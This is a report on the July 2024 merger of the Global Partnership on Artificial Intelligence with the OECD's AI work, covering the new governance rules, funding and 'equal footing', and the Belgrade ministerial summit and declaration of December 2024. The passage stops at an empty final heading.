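# The Belgrade summit of December 2024 and the merger of GPAI with the OECD's AI work

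## Why GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible development and use of AI. Canada and France proposed it, and 15 founding members launched it in June 2020. The abbreviation also stands for "general-purpose AI", an unrelated term. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly high-income countries that studies public policy and drafts standards for governments. The merged body kept the GPAI name, and its ministers held their first meeting since the merger in Belgrade on 4 December 2024.

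The immediate cause of the merger was a failed negotiation over hosting GPAI's staff. The underlying difficulties were older, and most came from how the founders divided the work.

### Origins and division of labour

On 7 June 2018, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada and President Emmanuel Macron of France called for an international study group that could become a global reference point for research and good practice (*Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Canada held the presidency that year of the G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies. At a G7 conference in December, the two governments announced a mandate for the group, by then called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019).

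France presented the plan to G7 leaders at the Biarritz summit it hosted in August 2019. That October Macron announced that the new body would have a centre of expertise in Paris under Inria, a French research institute, another in Montreal, and a secretariat at the OECD. The French launch announcement, *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, reposted by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, gives these details. The founders issued their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 15 June 2020. They were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. By 2024 GPAI had 29 members, which IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, breaks down as 28 countries and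 the EU.

The OECD was already working on the same subject. In May 2019 its members adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, or OECD AI Principles, a non-binding text and, according to the OECD, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of its ten parts are principles for those who build and use AI, covering inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments, such as funding research and preparing workers for change. GPAI copied all ten word for word into an annex of its *Terms of Reference* (2022) and required applicants to endorse either the annex or the original.

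Both organisations also had experts. The OECD's Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI) first met in early 2020 and drew unpaid volunteers from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. Under its terms of reference (OECD, 2024), the network advises but takes no official decisions, and OECD staff coordinate its groups. Government delegates meet in a separate body, the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), which has been an official body since early 2022.

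GPAI's counterpart, the Multistakeholder Experts Group, had about 150 members by late 2023 and much more freedom. Its working groups proposed projects, carried them out once member governments had approved them, and were responsible for the results. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. Inria supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, according to a GPAI FAQ (2021). A third centre later opened at NICT, a Japanese institute in Tokyo. The Secretariat in Paris organised meetings, ran elections and kept the accounts, but the Terms of Reference barred it from "any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. Every GPAI publication had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD.

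### Structure, money and mission

Andrew Wyckoff set out what went wrong with this design in the Brookings Institution commentary *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), which appeared on 20 September 2024, eleven weeks after the merger. He knows the subject from the inside. The think tank's profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*, records more than a decade as the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, when he oversaw the creation of its AI working party and the hosting of GPAI. He retired in July 2023, according to the OECD's own page on him, some months before the hosting arrangement was due to end. His verdict that GPAI belonged at the OECD is therefore a verdict in favour of his old department, and it needs checking against other documents where they exist. (He also dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year early, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

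Wyckoff begins with GPAI's structure, writing that Canada and France accepted the OECD as a legal and administrative convenience but had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. The United States, which stayed out until 2020, supported hosting GPAI at the OECD and suggested basing it on the OECD principles. Under the resulting compromise, the centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the substantive work, other countries had no clear way to contribute, and members came to see GPAI as belonging to its two founders. Members formally had more control than this suggests, since a council of all members approved the annual work plans and the budget. But the experts' own *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) supports his account of the imbalance. Only Canada and France provided the base funding for projects, and the new proposals for 2024 needed money from elsewhere.

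That money was hard to find. Wyckoff argues that a government can easily pay an international organisation but finds it nearly impossible to pay into another government's research centre. Countries had also joined expecting contributions to be minimal, in kind or voluntary. Because funding was uncertain, staff turned over frequently and GPAI lost its early momentum. He concludes that any new international body on AI needs at least 5 to 7 million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years, though he does not show how he reached the figure. In 2024, each member's contribution to the GPAI Secretariat was €54,000, or roughly €1.6 million in total if all 29 paid. That total is only loosely comparable with his figure, because the host governments funded the centres separately.

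Wyckoff gives most weight to the confusion over GPAI's mission. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that policy was a job for officials with formal mandates, meeting at places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should build practical tools for implementing policy. The 2022 Terms of Reference adopted the governments' position, stating that GPAI was to work on applying AI "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". But the same document invited practical recommendations from the experts and expressed the hope that their projects would inform policymaking, which left much room for misunderstanding. In her introduction to the 2023 annual report, Inma Martinez, who chaired the experts' group, praised "real solutions for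 real problems beyond policy", but also took pride in strategic advice that, she wrote, had found its way into executive orders and AI directives.

According to Wyckoff, this frustrated the experts and led to few useful outputs. The annual report counts 18 projects delivered in 2023, but that count doesn't show whether governments used the results. Meanwhile, the OECD, with advice from ONE AI, produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking AI incidents. Governments had wanted much the same sort of practical aids from GPAI.

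Wyckoff credits GPAI with one clear success, nearly doubling its membership in four years, with Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among the newcomers. He expected the merger to fix its remaining problems. Members would gain more say, OECD dues would stabilize the budget, and GPAI's work could feed directly into OECD policy recommendations. The new body would be diverse enough to avoid accusations of exclusivity and small enough to act quickly. He made these predictions before the merged body had much of a record to test them against.

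### The failed talks and the two options

Unlike these problems, the hosting agreement had a deadline. The OECD housed the Secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023, and GPAI's members spent part of that year negotiating a new one. In its later concept note on the merger, GPAI (2024) wrote that the talks "did not conclude successfully", but gave no reason. Members agreed to extend the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and at their New Delhi summit in December 2023 they welcomed a proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. Eighteen members initially took part, and the group met five times between January and May 2024.

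On 7 March 2024 it put two options to the Executive Council, where all members were represented at working level. GPAI could keep its governance structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The concept note does not record which option each member favoured.

There was a serious case for moving GPAI's secretariat out of the OECD, which would have preserved the existing rules and ended GPAI's reliance on a host with a rival AI programme. Under those rules, experts held six of the twelve seats on the Steering Committee and supplied one of its two chairs. The council could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so one government usually could not block the others. Countries outside the OECD, including India, which chaired GPAI in 2024, belonged to a partnership whose main decisions did not depend on the OECD. But the secretariat would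 have needed a new home and secure funding within months, from governments that had just failed to agree on terms with the old host. The move would also have left the overlap with ONE AI unchanged.

Few public statements favour independence, and those are mild. The closest is GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), in which ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". All 29 members adopted the text, according to an Indian minister quoted in Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). But the same paragraph of the declaration supports further engagement with the OECD and other bodies to avoid duplicating their work, so it is weak evidence that anyone wanted GPAI to leave the OECD. The experts' annual report, published a month earlier, proposes more contact with governments and more training. Its recommendations from that autumn's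 workshop in Montreal do not address where the Secretariat should be based.

Supporters of a joint body argued that it would reduce duplication and costs. GPAI had a working group on data governance while ONE AI had one on data and privacy, and both networks were working on AI and climate. One secretariat would replace two overlapping ones, and members' contributions would fall. The OECD's financial rules would apply automatically, so governments would not have to negotiate another memorandum on funding. That must have appealed to those that had failed to agree on one in 2023. The proposal also offered countries outside the OECD "equal footing", meaning the same rights in the partnership as OECD members.

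GPAI's Secretariat, which was based at the OECD, wrote the concept note at the members' request. The two fullest arguments for the merger, the note and Wyckoff's article, therefore come from people who worked at the OECD or had done so. The overlap between the expert groups is easy to verify from their titles and projects, but the savings are harder to judge because the note contains no cost estimate for the alternative.

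### From the March decision to New Delhi

The Executive Council chose the joint body at the same meeting on 7 March and set four priorities for it: keeping GPAI's identity and brand, including a broad range of countries, ensuring that operations served the members, and making it easy to work with experts, including those at the centres. These priorities look like concessions to anyone who feared that the OECD would simply absorb GPAI.

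Settling the details took until the last week of the extension. On 4 June the council approved a draft on condition that it say more about the role of the centres. One member, which the note does not name, then asked for further assurances on equal footing and budget oversight. The council approved the final version on 26 June and sent it to ministers for approval by 28 June, with silence counting as consent. GPAI's rules normally allowed two weeks for objections, but the chair could shorten the period, and the hosting arrangement had two days left.

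Ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, chaired by Jitin Prasada, an Indian minister of state, and reached a consensus on the plan, according to India's Press Information Bureau (*6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024*, 2024). In the New Delhi Declaration (GPAI, 2024), they announced "an integrated partnership with the OECD" and the merger of the two expert networks into one community. Three paragraphs earlier, they recalled their promise of the previous December to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". With OECD staff and OECD rules of procedure now in place, all that remained of that independence was a name, a brand and a membership wider than the OECD's.

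Indian officials described the deal in grander terms. On the day of the meeting, Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) cited unnamed government insiders on a plan to make GPAI the leading authority on AI, including its regulation, with OECD countries joining and membership reaching 65 by the following February. The declaration gives GPAI no regulatory power and sets no membership target. In its own announcement, the OECD (2024) described the deal more modestly, as combining the expertise of two organisations.

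The OECD put the initial membership at 44 countries. These were the 38 OECD members and six GPAI countries from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. (The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46, because Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026.) The European Union also takes part, but it is counted only in the earlier figure of 29 members, not in the 44. Without it, GPAI grew from 28 countries to 44, and all 16 newcomers were OECD members. India had wanted a larger place for developing countries, but the merger cut non-OECD countries' share of the membership from about a fifth to about a seventh.

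## What the founding document lays down

The rules of the merged body are in the concept note of 26 June 2024, which ministers annexed to the New Delhi Declaration. The note, titled *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* and numbered GPAI(2024)5/REV2, is eleven pages long. It is written mostly in the conditional, describing what the Plenary "would" do and what the centres "may" do. It does not expressly repeal the 2022 Terms of Reference, although the two texts conflict on many points.

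### The three governing bodies

The note creates a Council, a Plenary and a Steering Group, and gives most of the power to the Plenary.

| | Council | Plenary | Steering Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | All members, at ministerial level | All members | Interested member countries, the EU, stakeholder groups, the three centres, co-chairs of expert working groups |
| Who chairs | The Plenary's chair or co-chairs | One or more members, chosen each year by consensus | The Plenary's chair or co-chairs |
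| How often it meets | Normally once a year | At least twice a year | Frequently, for example once a month |
| What it does | Gives high-level direction, endorses the Plenary's decisions and outputs, normally adopts a declaration | Adopts the work programme and budget, admits members, approves and declassifies reports | Prepares proposals for the Plenary |
| How it decides | No separate rule | Consensus, at meetings or in writing | Takes no decisions |
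| Who else attends | The Plenary's stakeholder groups, at senior level | Business, civil society, trade unions, the technical community, the centres and working-group co-chairs, all as observers | No separate observers |

Declassifying a document means releasing it for publication. Members can admit other countries and international organisations as observers by consensus and in line with OECD rules. Observers may join discussions in the Plenary but cannot take part in decisions.

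The move to consensus lets a single member block the work programme, a report, an applicant or the choice of chair. Under GPAI's old Terms of Reference, 20 of the 29 members could outvote the rest on most questions. Expelling a member would also be harder. The old rules let ministers end a country's membership by a two-thirds vote if it had failed to meet its commitments on responsible AI. The concept note has no such procedure, and under consensus the country concerned could presumably block its own expulsion.

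Ministers lost some formal authority. The old Council held "ultimate decision-making authority", and at ministerial level it admitted new members and approved the themes of the experts' work. Under the note, the Plenary decides on members and the programme, and ministers endorse the results. A ministerial meeting that adopts no work plan is therefore within the rules.

The experts lost more. They held half of the old Steering Committee, which gave them a real say over the annual work plan and over which experts joined which working group. Decisions needed eight of the twelve votes, so neither the experts nor the governments could pass one alone. The new Steering Group only prepares business for the Plenary, where the experts have no vote. They still have access, since working-group co-chairs attend both bodies and anyone on the Steering Group may propose a project for discussion.

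### Why Serbia was in the chair at Belgrade

Temporary rules covered the months before the new bodies could choose their own leaders. India, which chaired GPAI, and the Slovak Republic, which chaired the OECD's working party AIGO, were to co-chair the Plenary until the end of 2024. Serbia would take over in 2025 with a co-chair that the Plenary was to choose at its first meeting, in autumn 2024.

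The Council had a different timetable. India would host an exceptional meeting in July, and Serbia, as GPAI's incoming chair, would chair another in the last quarter of the year. On 4 December 2024, Serbia was therefore due to chair the ministers' meeting while India and the Slovak Republic still led the Plenary. Serbia had this role because the old GPAI's members had elected it Lead Chair for 2024-25, according to GPAI's New Delhi Declaration. GPAI's record of the Belgrade meeting (GPAI, 2025) lists Jelena Begović, Serbia's science minister, as chair. From 2025, the same country or countries would lead all three bodies.

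For the rest of 2024 the Steering Group combined the governments on GPAI's old Steering Committee with those on AIGO's bureau, the small group of delegates who guide the working party. Some governments were on both, so the total was 15 countries and the EU. Only India and Serbia came from outside the OECD, almost the same proportion as in the whole membership. France, a co-founder of GPAI, was on neither list, though its research institute Inria had a seat as one of the three centres. The co-chairs of ten expert groups, four from GPAI and six from the OECD's network ONE AI, also took part.

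### The Secretariat and the experts

On paper, the Secretariat gained the most. GPAI's concept note makes the Secretariat's staff responsible for carrying out the whole work programme, whereas they were once kept out of the substance of the experts' work. They convene the meetings, draft the reports, build the databases and coordinate the expert groups.

They do this "under the direction of the members", in consultation with the experts and subject to OECD rules on procedure, spending and data protection. Members can reject or amend what the staff produce, but they will usually be reacting to a text the Secretariat has already outlined and written. This gives the Secretariat considerable influence over content without a vote.

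The Secretariat may also invite experts, to balance disciplines, regions, sectors and gender. It already did this for ONE AI, according to the OECD's *About AIGO*, so here the OECD's practice replaced GPAI's. GPAI's old Terms of Reference let qualified people nominate themselves and called for a balance between them and governments' nominees. The Executive Council appointed experts for three-year terms, with a ceiling of six per member country. The concept note drops the time limits and sets no ceiling, but it doesn't mention self-nomination. An independent researcher now needs an invitation from the Secretariat or a nomination from a member.

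The resulting expert community, which the note calls "informal", brings together people from government, business, universities and civil society to advise on policy, research and technical questions. GPAI's experts used to run their own projects, but their groups now work on projects in line with the programme and advise on reports that the Secretariat writes. This deals with the old confusion over their part in policy by giving them a recognised route into policy reports. The drawback is that governments have the final say over those reports.

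Every member is also invited to designate national AI institutes to join the community. These are public research bodies or private non-profit institutes with substantial AI research, and they could help to develop projects and expand them in particular regions. The old rules already allowed such institutes to support individual projects with the Executive Council's approval. The note offers no money for the institutes, so their own countries would have to pay.

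Canada, France and Japan continue to fund GPAI's three Expert Support Centres (later renamed Centres of the GPAI Expert Community). Each centre has a seat on the Steering Group, which none had on the old Steering Committee, and attends the Plenary as an observer. The centres may propose practical projects and lead ventures such as a planned "Lab, Incubator, and Academy", but they no longer have the main role in supporting the experts, because the Secretariat now coordinates the working groups. The founding document includes no plans for new centres but leaves the possibility open.

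### Two routes to publication

The centres' freedom depends on whether a project belongs to the official work programme. For example, GPAI's experts might want to help employers check hiring software for bias.

If the Plenary has put a subject in the work programme, the result might be a report. The Secretariat would draft an outline with the relevant experts, send it to the Steering Group for comments, and then send a revised outline to the Plenary for comments. The Secretariat would then write the full report in consultation with the experts and submit it to the Plenary, which could ask for changes or approve and declassify it. The report would appear on a GPAI webpage hosted by the OECD, with the logos of both organisations.

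The Plenary would therefore see the report at least twice, and it only has to meet twice a year. If members waited for a meeting each time, approval could easily take six months from the first outline, though they can also decide in writing between meetings. Because approval requires consensus, one government could hold up a report whose findings it disliked.

If CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, preferred to build a bias-checking tool outside the work programme and try it out with a few companies, it would inform the members through the Secretariat. They would have three weeks to comment on the proposal and on its use of a brand related to GPAI's. The tool would carry that brand, with a logo and colours that link it to GPAI but mark it as separate. It would receive no money from the partnership's budget, so CEIMIA would need Canadian funding or other supporters.

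The note gives no procedure for a member that objects to such a project. Members have a right to comment, but the text does not give them a veto. Under the old rules, a single member's objection was enough to stop a centre's planned collaboration with an outside funder or partner, if the collaboration was significant. On paper, the centres therefore gained some freedom outside the programme in return for using a lesser brand. The Plenary could still take up CEIMIA's tool later, and if it approved the tool, both official logos would apply.

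Other products face lighter checks than reports. For a new database, the Secretariat must consult the Steering Group and the Plenary before launch, but the workflow lists no formal approval. For a workshop, it only has to inform them and send the Plenary a summary afterwards. The lighter checks make sense if governments mainly worry about policy conclusions appearing in their name, but less so for a database that ranks or compares countries, which can be just as sensitive.

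### Who pays

The note replaces the old €54,000 contribution from each member with funding mainly from the core budget of the OECD's AI programme, to which all OECD countries contribute. Members that do not pay into that budget owe an annual fee, initially €20,000.

The six countries from outside the OECD were in this position. Their fees add up to €120,000 a year, though the note does not give this total. The old contributions would have brought in about thirteen times as much if everyone had paid. The total is also far below the minimum of $5 million a year that Wyckoff, in his Brookings commentary, thought a new AI body needed. It equals about 0.05% of the OECD's core budget for 2024, which its *Member countries budget contributions* puts at €229.9 million.

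The OECD's budget therefore pays for the work. The 22 OECD countries that had belonged to the old GPAI could stop paying a separate contribution, while the 16 that had never joined would now help to fund it through their ordinary dues. This fits the promise of lower costs for members. But the note gives no figure for the OECD's AI budget and does not indicate whether it would grow to replace the lost contributions, so readers cannot tell from it whether GPAI would have more money or less. The budget does not cover Council meetings, which the chair country normally pays for, so Serbia was expected to pay for the Belgrade meeting.

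The EU was a full member of the old GPAI but does not contribute to the OECD's budget, according to an OECD page on the relationship. The rule on fees, read literally, would make the EU a seventh payer and raise the total to €140,000. This may be unintended, and the founding document does not address it.

### How equal is "equal footing"?

Under the note, there are to be "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect" of the partnership's operation. This applies to discussions, decisions, the work programme and the admission of new members.

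Before the merger, none of the six countries from outside the OECD shared in the decisions of its Digital Policy Committee, which oversees AIGO. An OECD resolution (2022) allows three kinds of outside partner in the organisation's committees. Invitees come to individual meetings. Participants may attend regularly and propose agenda items, but like Invitees they take no part in decisions and cannot serve as chair. Only Associates share in decision-making. The latest version of the committee's *Participation Plan*, from May 2023, listed no Associates. Argentina, Brazil and Singapore were Participants, India and Senegal were Invitees, and Serbia was not on the list.

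The merger was a real improvement on this. All six could now help to decide the OECD-backed work programme on AI, block a proposal they opposed and compete for the chair. The price was also fairly low. Under the OECD's fees for 2024, a Participant in a committee paid €13,800 and had no say in decisions, while an Associate usually paid €26,000 or €65,800. GPAI's fee of €20,000 fell in between, but it covered only GPAI. An Associate of the Digital Policy Committee would also have had rights in its five working parties, which deal with subjects such as privacy and digital security.

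The founding document extends the promise to jobs, stating that arrangements were under way to let nationals of every member country apply for posts in the Secretariat. The following summer, the OECD's *Junior Policy Analysts* (2025), a recruitment notice for its AI division, invited applications from nationals of "OECD or GPAI member countries".

Members have a less equal say over money. GPAI's members approve the partnership's budget together, but the note adds that this budget will ultimately form part of the overall OECD budget. The note also subjects GPAI's activities to OECD rules, and under the *Financial Regulations of the Organisation* (2013), the OECD's Secretary-General proposes the overall budget and the OECD Council approves it. The OECD Council is separate from the GPAI Council and consists of representatives of the OECD's member countries. The other six GPAI countries have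 no seat. The European Commission may speak and make proposals there but has no vote, according to the OECD's summary of its status.

If GPAI agreed on a budget and the OECD Council then cut it, six of GPAI's 44 members could not take part in the Council's decision. In the old GPAI, the members' vote on the Secretariat's budget was final, and India or Senegal had the same vote as France or the United States.

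GPAI's members can agree their own working methods by consensus, but the partnership operates under OECD rules of procedure that only OECD members can change. Its principles also come from the OECD. New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, which the OECD (2024) updated in the year of the merger. Countries that endorsed the copy in GPAI's 2022 Terms of Reference endorsed the earlier wording. Applicants complete their entry by exchanging letters with the OECD, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

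This arrangement can fairly be defended. OECD countries pay for nearly everything, and few governments would give final control of their money to a body in which others could veto its use. The six also gained a veto over what GPAI does with its budget once it has one. Still, "equal footing" applies only among members in GPAI's meetings, and not to the OECD Council, which has the final say on the money and the rules.

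The Secretariat finished the note before any of the new bodies had met, so it is evidence only of what members agreed to try. It cannot show whether governments would use their vetoes, whether the Steering Group would meet every month or whether OECD countries would ever overrule GPAI on its budget. The Council was supposed to adopt a declaration each year, but the note contains no separate rule for what should happen if ministers disagreed about the text.

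## What the ministers did in Belgrade

### The first Plenary

The merged GPAI held its first Plenary at the OECD's conference centre in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024, three weeks before the Belgrade summit. Delegates reviewed progress on the 2024 work plan and discussed a draft plan for 2025 with about 20 projects. According to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024), some OECD countries had concerns about the procedure for adopting the 2025 plan and the timetable for carrying it out, and the final version had to wait for further consultation.

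The Tokyo centre does not name these countries or suggest that they objected to particular projects. The centre had a stake in the plan because it was due to manage a project on "agentic AI", meaning systems that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. But its account fits the official record, which shows that the plan was still in preparation at Belgrade. The first members known to have slowed the plan were OECD countries, although the consensus rule is the strongest protection that the six countries from outside the OECD have.

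The Plenary was also supposed to choose a new Steering Group and a co-chair to serve with Serbia in 2025. The Slovak Republic held the co-chair position by the time ministers met, which kept it in the leadership for a second year. Neither the Tokyo centre's report nor GPAI's record of the Belgrade meeting mentions a Steering Group for 2025.

On 14 November, experts from the two former networks met for the first time since the merger. That day Yuko Harayama, the head of the Tokyo centre, presented three project proposals for 2025 to the Expert Group on AI Futures, an OECD group whose co-chairs included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to an OECD meeting summary (2025), the first project would analyse agentic AI and develop a way to classify such systems. The second would look for "red lines" in high-risk industries, meaning limits on AI that were technically achievable and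 politically feasible. The third would collect tools and good practices for building safety into AI systems from the start. GPAI's members were also reviewing the proposals.

The experts welcomed the ideas but steered the discussion towards their group's speciality, writing scenarios of how AI might develop and affect particular sectors. One suggested updating the OECD's existing scheme for classifying AI systems instead of creating a new one for agents. Others warned against duplication because GPAI already had so many projects under way. Reducing duplication had been a main argument for the merger, but putting the experts in one community had evidently not been enough to achieve it. Participants also asked for a way to handle internal disagreements. One expert proposed publishing the range of opinions instead of seeking agreement, though governments would still have to approve any official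 report by consensus.

### A short meeting inside a large conference

The Belgrade summit of 3 and 4 December was mainly a public conference. The Serbian Ministry of Science, Technological Development and Innovation's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit opened in Belgrade* (2024) reports more than 130 delegates and 1,000 experts. The United Nations Development Programme helped Serbian institutions organise the event, according to the Government of Serbia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024). The OECD's full programme (2024) has 26 sessions on subjects from medical diagnostics to self-driving cars, and includes presentations of Expo Belgrade 2027 and a Serbian biotechnology campus.

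The ministers' Council was one of those sessions and met in a separate hall, while eight others took place elsewhere in the Palace of Serbia. The OECD planned to broadcast all the public sessions, but its early programme, *2024 GPAI Summit Serbia* (2024), does not list the Council among them.

At the public opening, the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, set out four priorities for the partnership. In the prepared text of his speech, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (OECD, 2024), he announced a toolkit to help governments apply the OECD AI Principles and a common framework for reporting AI incidents. An index and a database would let countries compare their AI investment, skills and computing power, and a technical standard would measure AI's environmental impact. Some of this work was already under way at the OECD, whose review of the year, *More partnerships,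 more insights, better tools*, reports "significant progress" on the index in 2024. Cormann did not mention agentic AI or red lines.

Accounts differ on how many countries attended the Council. Jelena Begović, the Serbian minister in the chair, told reporters that all 45 countries present had agreed on the declaration, according to *Begovic* (2024), a report by the Serbian news agency Tanjug. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Serbia Summit 2024* (2024) puts the number of participating member countries at 44. But the annex to GPAI's record lists confirmed heads of delegation for only 36 of the 44 countries, plus the EU. Five of the 36 joined online: Ireland, Senegal, Singapore, South Korea and Türkiye.

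The minister's figure was probably the number of parties to the declaration (44 countries and the EU), not the number attending. The annex is better evidence of attendance because it lists people by name, though it may omit late arrivals or countries that sent only junior staff.

The list of heads of delegation includes all six countries from outside the OECD. The eight missing countries are Austria, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, New Zealand and Spain. Six of these had never belonged to GPAI before the merger. The list therefore covers 10 of the 16 countries that the merger brought in, compared with 26 of the 28 existing members. The newcomers had gained their membership through the OECD and may have felt less attached to GPAI, but one meeting in early December is weak evidence of a country's commitment.

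"Ministers" is also a loose term for those who came, since Japan sent a vice-minister and the Slovak Republic a state secretary. The annex gives no job titles for the 36 heads of delegation, but it puts "H.E." (His or Her Excellency) before 25 of their names and only Mr, Ms or Dr before the other eleven. Business, trade unions and the technical community each had a representative, as did UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The annex lists nobody for civil society, one of the groups that the founding document includes in Council meetings.

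### Reports to the Council

The Council met for two and a half hours. Begović welcomed the delegations, and speakers from the Slovak Republic, India and the OECD followed. India had four weeks left as the Plenary's co-chair before the handover, but the declaration describes the summit as taking place under Serbia and the Slovak Republic.

Karine Perset, then acting head of the OECD's AI division, reported on the Plenary for the Secretariat. She covered participation, the subjects under discussion and upcoming events. The record of her report does not mention the concerns that had held up the work plan, though she may have raised them.

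The heads of the three Expert Support Centres described their work between the report on the Plenary and the debate on the declaration. Harayama spoke about the SAFE Project on generative AI safety, which the Tokyo centre ran across several expert groups instead of within one. Japan's delegate promised continued support for the centre, which had opened that July. The three centres also had exhibition booths at the conference, and that afternoon their heads joined Indian, Slovak and OECD officials for a public panel on the partnership's prospects in 2025.

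Perset spoke again to close this part of the meeting. She told ministers that the Secretariat was developing a work plan for 2025 and gave "a preliminary outline of the proposed projects". The record contains no other details of the plan, such as the names, number or cost of the projects, and no debate or decision on them. The three November proposals and Cormann's speech suggest what the outline may have contained, but they do not confirm it.

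The Plenary was responsible for adopting the plan, but ministers were supposed to give general direction. This was difficult because members had not agreed on the outline. The ministers' only written direction was in the declaration.

### The declaration

Delegations had already negotiated the text in drafting sessions. The only late change in the record was the removal of "we" from the start of each sentence, which one member requested and the chair accepted as a matter of style.

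In the firmest statement of the final version, published by GPAI (2024), ministers confirmed that the initiative is officially called GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". The name had been unclear, since Cormann had spoken of the "Integrated Partnership" the day before and the Tokyo centre was writing about "GPAI 2.0". Keeping the name GPAI had been one of the members' priorities in March.

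The text is less definite about the organisation itself. Ministers supported Serbia's "continued effort to drive consensus on its new model", which suggests that some members still had questions about the arrangement they had approved in the summer. They described the centres and the expert community as supporting this model, "in collaboration and convergence with the work of the OECD". They also called GPAI "unique, diverse and inclusive", but left out the word "independent", which the New Delhi Declaration had still used five months earlier.

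For future work, ministers listed:

- employment and labour
- data governance, protection and privacy
- intellectual property
- identifying and reducing risks
- environmental impacts
- sustainable agriculture
- biotechnology
- global divides in access to AI, including those affecting women and people with disabilities

The list follows the words "such as" and does not rank its items. Almost any of the projects known from November would fit under risk, so the list would not have helped the Plenary choose among 20 of them. Biotechnology may be on the list because of the host's interests, given the campus on the conference programme.

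Ministers also invited new members that share a commitment to the OECD AI Principles, including developing and emerging economies. Several delegations had stressed the need for a diverse membership. The declaration names no candidates and sets no target. Its last paragraph commits members to meet again in Bratislava, where the Slovak Republic was to host the next Council at the end of 2025.

The declaration does not mention the Plenary, the Steering Group, the Secretariat, the budget or the work plan, whereas the GPAI declaration from New Delhi named all the governing bodies. The omission does not affect those bodies' powers, which come from the founding document, and a public declaration need not deal with administration. But the Council's tasks include endorsing the Plenary's decisions, and neither the declaration nor the record contains an endorsement of anything the Plenary did in November.

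Serbian officials claimed more for the declaration than its text supports. The Government of Serbia's *Belgrade Declaration receives full support* describes it as being about the regulation of AI, and Begović later said that it insisted on mechanisms for regulating AI legally and ethically, but it contains no such mechanisms. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources kept closer to the wording, describing the declaration as a commitment to the OECD AI Principles and to promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

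### UNESCO and "gender"

The only open disagreement in GPAI's record was over a suggestion to add a reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding standard from 2021. Begović replied that members were "not fully aligned" on this and proposed keeping to the outcome of the negotiations. She added that working with UNESCO, which had a representative on the list of participants, remained important to GPAI.

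The refusal is striking because ministers in New Delhi had reaffirmed the UNESCO Recommendation in the same sentence as the OECD's. The record does not show who wanted the reference or who opposed it. The objection may have come from one of the 16 new members, which had no part in the old GPAI's declarations, or from an older member that had changed its mind. The Belgrade text cites only the OECD's standard. That matters most to countries outside the OECD, which could help write UNESCO's Recommendation as members of UNESCO but had no vote on the OECD's.

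A dispute over the word "gender" ended differently, with the word kept in the declaration and one delegation's reading of it added in a footnote to the record. The delegation, also unnamed, stated in writing that it understood the term as in Article 7(3) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. That article defines gender as the two sexes, male and female, within the context of society. The footnote let the delegation register its reading without blocking the text in a body that needs everyone's consent.

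### Agreed in the room, adopted later

All delegations supported the declaration's text on 4 December, but one asked for more time for internal approvals. The Council agreed to treat the declaration as adopted once every delegation had completed its approvals. The Tokyo centre's statement that the Council adopted it at the meeting is therefore slightly wrong. According to Galjuš in *Slovakia wants to continue leading global AI governance*, a Slovak ministry more accurately reported only an agreement on the text.

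The delegation that needed time was almost certainly the EU. Begović told reporters that day that the EU still had an administrative procedure to complete by the end of the year, Tanjug reported. The European Commission had announced in November that it intended to negotiate and endorse the declaration, but the EU's governments also had to approve it in the Council of the European Union, which is unrelated to GPAI's Council.

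On 18 December, the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Ministerial Declaration of the Summit* (2024) gave governments until noon the next day to vote yes or no. All of them voted in favour, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2024), dated 19 December. On 26 December, Serbia's science ministry announced that 44 countries and the EU had officially adopted the declaration, as Tanjug (2024) reported.

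This delay is poor evidence of European doubts about the merger. An earlier notice, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) of 26 July, shows that the EU approved the New Delhi Declaration and the founding document in the same way, 22 days after the New Delhi meeting ended. The EU approved the Belgrade text after 15 days.

### How much of the merger was in operation

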